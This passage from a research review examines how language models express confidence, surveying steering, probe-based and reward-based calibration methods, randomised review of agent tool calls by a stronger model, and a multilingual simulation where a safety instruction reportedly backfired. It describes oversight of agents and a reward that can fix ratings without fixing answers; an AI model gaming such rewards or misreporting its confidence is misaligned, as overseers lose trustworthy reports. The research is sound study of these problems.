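|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 20 | 14 | 66.5 |
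| Towards high confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 |

Steering the model toward higher confidence tripled the number of wrong answers, though about half of the extra answers it gave were right. Steering it toward lower confidence made it withhold many right answers. The steering seems to have changed how readily the model answered, with little effect on its ability to identify which of its answers were wrong.

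Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the confidence the model needed before answering. The first figure is hard to interpret because they measured confidence in abstaining by the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. They also chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the difference between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The vector may therefore represent willingness to answer as much as belief that the answer is right.

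A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the two are hard to separate in stated confidence too. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They were told only afterwards that they could give the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it.

A model's stated confidence was usually higher for an answer it gave the user than for one it withheld. It was also usually higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, but less reliably, by an average of 16 percentage points. Token probabilities showed no such difference in reliability. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. For the four models without extended reasoning, the rest still predicted which answers they would withhold, but it was no better than chance at predicting which were right.

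The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier could distinguish an answer the model would later give from one it would withhold about 94% of the time, using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it. A similar classifier could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only 66% of the time. Steering the model along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

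This gives more reason to doubt that stated confidence is a good moderator in tests of self-critique, since a high rating may partly reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer. It also means that lowering a model's confidence on all its answers could make it give up right answers as well as wrong ones, as the 10% tag did.

### Correcting the rating but not the answer

Several methods for reducing overconfidence lower the confidence a model reports without correcting its wrong answers. The lower rating can still be useful to users and in abstention rules.

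The simplest method changes who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were 26% more confident in their own answers than in the same answers attributed to a user. That figure is an average over six models for confidence ratings in words, such as "very high", and the difference for one model, Qwen3 30B, reached 46 points. For ratings in percentages, the average difference was 18 points. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8 to 22 points.

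In the main experiment, the researchers placed each of the four answer options in turn in the model's reply, so three out of four were wrong and the model hadn't chosen most of them. It still rated them higher than when a user offered them. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answers as the user's reduced the total to between 135% and 243% and cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, without any training.

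Moving an answer into the user's message may also make errors easier to correct. In Tsui's experiments, models without special training in reasoning corrected planted errors far more often when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply. The same change lowered confidence in one study and increased correction in another, but neither study measured both. An experiment that did could show whether the model corrected the errors in which it lost the most confidence, which would be a fairly direct test of the within-model reading.

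Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They had two small models (Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced the models' wrong answers with the right ones, selected the cases where this made the model much less confident, and traced which components of the network produced the difference.

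Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than half a million connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The high ratings therefore seem to come largely from a fairly small mechanism that doesn't depend much on the question.

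Steering just ten components reduced the calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 49 points to 11 in Qwen and from 57 to 2 in Llama. The best reductions on exam questions were smaller, about a third in Qwen and 57% in Llama.

However, a very low calibration error can be misleading. A model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence has an error of zero, but its ratings don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects this problem better. In Llama, the steering strength that reduced the calibration error to 2 points had a Brier score of 0.161. A slightly weaker setting had a calibration error of 6 points but a better Brier score, 0.146.

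### Lowering confidence only where the model is wrong

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a more selective method in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. Two small models solved mathematics problems and ended each reply with a "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B said it was confident 97.5% of the time, so its ratings were nearly useless as a warning of errors.

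In probe-conditioned head intervention, a probe reads the model's activations after the model has written its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is a confident error. If the probability is at least 50%, the method strengthens or weakens the output of certain attention heads in the next few layers, by amounts learned from labelled examples. Otherwise it makes no change.

| Model and place of intervention | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
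|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the rating | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before the rating | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The method worked less well in Gemma, especially when it acted on the tokens between the answer and the last token before the rating. Allowing the later layers to use only the answer from the earlier text raised Gemma's figure from 9.5% to 40.4%, but also changed 6.1% of the ratings on right answers. Li and colleagues also found that the probe distinguished right from wrong answers less well in Gemma, which gave the method less information to use.

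The intervention at the last token could make Qwen's "yes" much more reliable for users. Suppose 78 of every 100 answers Qwen marks "yes" are right, roughly what its original calibration error suggests. After the intervention, Qwen would still mark about 74 of them "yes", and 70 of those would be right. A "yes" would then be correct about 95% of the time instead of 78%. But all 22 wrong answers would remain wrong, because the intervention acts only after the model has written its answer.

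Ordinary steering, which pushed every reply in the same direction, changed less than 1% of the confident errors in either model. This supports the idea that a fixed push can be too weak to change confident errors even when a more targeted method works.

A next step would be to use the probe to decide when a model should try again. This would combine a method that can find confident errors with one that sometimes gets a model to correct them. In the example above, about two-thirds of the answers newly marked "no" would be wrong, well above the break-even share of 36% for Theron's Qwen model. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different Qwen models and Theron inserted doubt in the middle of a solution, not at the end.

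### Changing confidence to get better answers

In debate, better confidence ratings can improve the answers, because each model can take the others' confidence into account. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had pairs of different models debate with and without confidence scores. Without retraining the models, they adjusted each score using a formula fitted to that model's earlier answers, so that an overconfident model's scores would come down.

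When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, sharing adjusted confidence scores raised the pair's accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3%. Part of that gain could come from how the system settled disagreements. With scores, it took the more confident model's answer, and without them it chose at random. But the models' individual answers also improved. Llama's accuracy at the end of the debate rose from 76.7% to 83.4%, so the scores must have affected the debate itself.

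Lin and Hooi also looked at cases where one model corrected the other. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, Phi-4's average starting confidence was 81 and GPT-4o-mini's was 72. This fits the within-model reading, since the less confident model changed its answer. But the figures cover only successful corrections, and testing whether confidence made a difference would require comparing them with cases where GPT-4o-mini kept its wrong answer.

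Training can go further by penalising a model for being confidently wrong. Zhu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in their work on debate. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for stating confidence w is:

- ln(w) if the answer is right
- ln(1 − w) if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer at 60% confidence carries a penalty of 0.92, while one at 95% carries a penalty of 3.00. A model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, so it can't do better by always claiming to be unsure.

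This reward avoids the very small gradient that ordinary reinforcement learning has on a confident error, because the model can reduce its penalty just by stating a lower confidence rating. This also means the reward can fix the rating without fixing the answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a second reward for being right. They trained the models during debates so that the models would also learn to use each other's ratings.

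For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained the same models to choose the best answer in a debate without the confidence reward. When both kinds of debate started from varied answers, the confidence reward raised average accuracy across six question sets by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results ranged from a gain of 5.2 points on one set for Qwen to a loss of 0.1 on another for Llama. Qwen's debates also corrected more of its initially wrong answers after training with the confidence reward. Zhu and colleagues counted all errors together, so this doesn't show whether the debates corrected more of the confident ones.

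A model can also learn from written criticism of its confidence. In *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared a model's reasoning with a reference solution and explained why the stated confidence was too high or too low. The researchers then trained the model on critiques covering 2,000 questions.

This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 22.6 to 17.9 points on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and from 60.9 to 58.8 points on hard mathematics problems. It made almost no difference on simpler factual questions. Training the model to state 80% confidence when it was right and 20% when it was wrong worked nearly as well on StrategyQA, with an error of 19.3 points. Asking the untrained model to critique its own confidence made calibration worse on both sets of factual questions.

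Accuracy rose too, from 65.1% to 69.0% on StrategyQA and from 37.8% to 40.0% on the mathematics problems. But judging by the percentages, each test had only about 230 questions, so the gains amount to nine and five more correct answers, and either could easily be due to chance. After training, the model still greatly overestimated its accuracy on the mathematics problems.

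## Randomised trials in which the average concealed subgroups

An average can hide groups that respond differently. The *HACK* study averaged its main results over six models, so readers cannot check whether this happened. Two experiments from 2026 report effects for separate groups, though neither measured confidence. One randomised when a stronger model would review an AI agent's actions, and the other gave a safety instruction to groups of simulated people in 16 languages.

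### Reviewing an agent's actions at random

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a database search. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to have a stronger model review these calls before they run. The agents were two fairly small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer was GPT-6 Luna.

In τ-bench Retail, one of the tests, the agent handles requests from a shop's simulated customers, such as cancelling an order. Each call the agent proposed had a 50% chance of going to the reviewer instead of running at once. The reviewer could see the conversation and the shop's policies, but not the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, and the outcome was whether it completed the task.

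Choosing at random which calls to review avoids the bias that arises when a system reviews only the calls that look risky. Because each call is randomised separately, a single run also contains many small experiments.

The effect of one review on the final outcome is conditional on everything that has happened in the run so far. It also depends on later reviews. Suppose the agent is about to look up the wrong order, and a review could catch the mistake. That review adds little if a review of the later call to cancel the order would catch the mistake anyway, but it could save the task if nobody checks the later calls. A review can also change which calls the agent goes on to make.

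Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of a review both when later reviews are still assigned at random and when there are no later reviews. They also estimated the gain from reviewing every call of one type and no others. The results below are for the case with random later reviews, which needs the fewest assumptions. The other estimates rely on a statistical model because very few runs happen to have the required pattern of reviews. For example, if ten more calls follow, only about one run in 1,024 will have no later reviews.

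They checked the statistical model by running GPT-5 nano under nine review policies, 456 times each. Both the direct and modelled estimates were positive for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the statistical model's 95% interval for eight.

### Estimating the effect of one review

The method is called augmented inverse-probability weighting. A prediction model, trained on other runs, first estimates the chance of success with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). The actual outcome Y then corrects the prediction. With a 50% chance of review, each call gets this score:

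- Reviewed: (m₁ − m₀) + 2(Y − m₁)
- Not reviewed: (m₁ − m₀) − 2(Y − m₀)

The 2 is one divided by the 50% chance, so each reviewed call also represents a similar unreviewed call. The estimated effect for a group of calls is their average score.

Suppose the true chance of success is 80% with a review and 60% without, but the model predicts 70% and 60%. The predictions alone would put the effect at 10 points. The reviewed calls will have an average score of 0.10 + 2(0.80 − 0.70) = 0.30 and the others 0.10, so the overall average is 0.20, the true effect. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate because the chance of review is known exactly, though good predictions make it less noisy.

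### Where the average and the subgroups differed

In the shop test, reviews helped GPT-5 nano with both read calls, which look something up, and write calls, which change the database. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had an average effect close to zero. But reviewing the read calls that look up a customer's account details had a positive effect, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Someone who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing read calls altogether.

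The second test, ToolSandbox, has the agent use a simulated phone and gives partial credit. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

The two agents' results for read calls may differ because Haiku made fewer mistakes for the reviewer to fix. An agent's average also gives more weight to the calls it makes often, so the two averages could differ even if reviewing each type of call helps both agents equally. Two agents are too few to separate these explanations, and Sawarni and colleagues leave open whether reviews become less useful as agents improve.

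### How much of the difference could be chance

The timestamp result is worth following up, but it could easily be luck. ToolSandbox has 49 overlapping groups of calls, and the intervals don't account for the number of comparisons. For a single group with no true effect, a result as strong as the timestamp tool's would occur about 1.8% of the time. Among 49 independent groups, at least one would show such a result about 58% of the time. The overlap between groups lowers that figure, but it would still be about 45% for the 33 individual tools alone.

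It's also unclear whether the tool differs from the rest of its group. If its calls are about as noisy as the others, the widths of the two intervals imply that it accounts for about an eighth of the group's calls and that the rest gained about 1.1 points. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, before correcting for the search through many groups. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing promising tools in new trials, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

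Even a real difference between groups wouldn't show that errors in one group are harder to fix. An intervention can help one group and harm another just because the first fails more often. This follows from the break-even rule for agents in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), which is much like the one for self-critique. In the paper's tests, intervening lowered success by up to 26 points on tasks that agents usually completed, and raised it by 2.8 points on ALFWorld, simulated household tasks that they usually failed.

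A study of confidence would face the same problem as the debate results, because an agent's confident calls are probably right more often than its hesitant ones. A fair test has to compare confident wrong calls with hesitant wrong calls.

Sawarni and colleagues didn't include confidence among their moderators, which were mostly the tool the agent was calling and what had happened earlier in the run. The agent could therefore have been unusually confident, unusually hesitant or neither when it made the account-detail and timestamp calls. The researchers do suggest that future trials look at moments when an agent "expresses unwarranted confidence".

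Their design would suit such a trial. A separate copy of the agent could rate its confidence in each call before the call is randomly assigned to be reviewed or not, and someone could later check which calls were wrong. That would test the within-model reading on actions instead of answers. Testing the across-model reading would require many more than two agents.

### A safety instruction in 16 languages

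The other experiment concerns harmful behaviour, which most of the evidence on confident errors does not cover. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, had ten copies of a model play people confined in a facility, where the rules pressed them into increasingly coercive and sexual acts over 15 turns. Some or all of the copies received a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and resist group pressure. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations across four studies.

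The main outcome is a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective statements)

Each z is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average. Keyword lists identified the sexual and protective statements, and brackets or asterisks marked the private thoughts. A higher index is supposed to mean a worse outcome.

The table compares groups in which every copy had the instruction with groups in which none did. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference in means measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the instruction helped.

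| Study | Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B | −2.72 | +0.53 |
| 4 | GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| 4 | Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

In Study 1, the instruction helped in English (p < 0.001) and made the index worse in Japanese (p = 0.038). Fukui calls this "alignment backfire", and it appeared only in Llama. The instruction had no clear effect in Japanese on the other two models, and of those two, only GPT-4o-mini showed a clear effect in English.

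Study 1, which found the reversal, was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. Fukui registered Study 2 halfway through and the other two before collecting data.

Study 2 extended the test to 16 languages, again with Llama. The table gives the change in the index, calculated from the paper's averages for each language. (The paper also lists changes of its own, such as +1.87 for Dutch and −2.49 for English, but these don't match its averages.)

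| Language | Change from 0% to 100% of copies instructed | Change from 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| French | +0.44 | +0.01 |
| Chinese | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Japanese | +0.21 | +0.36 |
| Dutch | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Korean | +0.17 | −0.20 |
| Arabic | +0.12 | +1.09 |
| Thai | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Italian | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Swedish | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Portuguese | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Turkish | −0.27 | +0.52 |
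| German | −0.35 | +0.23 |
| Polish | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Russian | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| English | −1.03 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −1.04 | −0.88 |

The average change from 0% to 100% is −0.17, a slight improvement. It conceals large improvements in English and Spanish and little or no benefit in about half of the languages. A test in English alone would have made the instruction look about six times as effective as it was on average.

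Whether the instruction did harm in any language is much less certain. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index had risen or fallen, then reported that the two sets were completely separate (p < 0.001). Sorting them that way guarantees the separation, so the p-value is meaningless.

The last column is a better check because it uses runs that played no part in the sorting. In 12 of the 16 languages, the index moved in the same direction as before, and chance alone would produce at least 12 matches about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the languages really differ. But Fukui found no significant overall increase in the eight languages where the index had risen, so the instruction may simply have failed there.

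### What the index measures

The index is also a poor measure of harm. In Study 2, the two sets of languages differed almost entirely in the characters' private thoughts, written in brackets or asterisks. Sexual content fell about equally in both, by 0.23 standard deviations where the index rose and 0.20 where the index fell. The apparent harm was mostly extra private thoughts, which could mean the characters were withdrawing, as Fukui argues, or thinking harder about whether to comply.

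Refusals in Study 1 also cast doubt on the index. When the facility tried to enforce silence, Japanese-speaking characters refused 74% of the time if all had the instruction and 52% if none did. Fukui argues that their protective statements were mostly vague appeals to group harmony that didn't help the victims. Even if so, such appeals made up about 89% of protective statements with or without the instruction, so they don't easily explain why the index rose.

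A second index, for "dissociation", rose in 15 of the 16 languages. The index adds private thoughts and protective statements and subtracts sexual content, so an instruction that increases protective statements and reduces sexual content, as intended, would raise it.

Language may not be the cause either. Fukui always gave the instruction in English, so Llama may have had more trouble applying it while writing in another language. Giving the instruction in Japanese as well would have tested this. Claude translated the other materials, and no native speakers reviewed them.

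None of this shows that the instruction worked least where Llama was most overconfident, because Fukui didn't measure confidence in any language. The closest substitute is how badly the characters behaved without the instruction. Across the 16 languages, the correlation between the starting index and the change from 0% to 100% is almost exactly zero, so the instruction didn't work less well where the index started higher. Regression to the mean could hide such a pattern, though, because the same runs supply both the starting index and the change. Differences between the translated keyword lists could also make one language look worse than another at the start.
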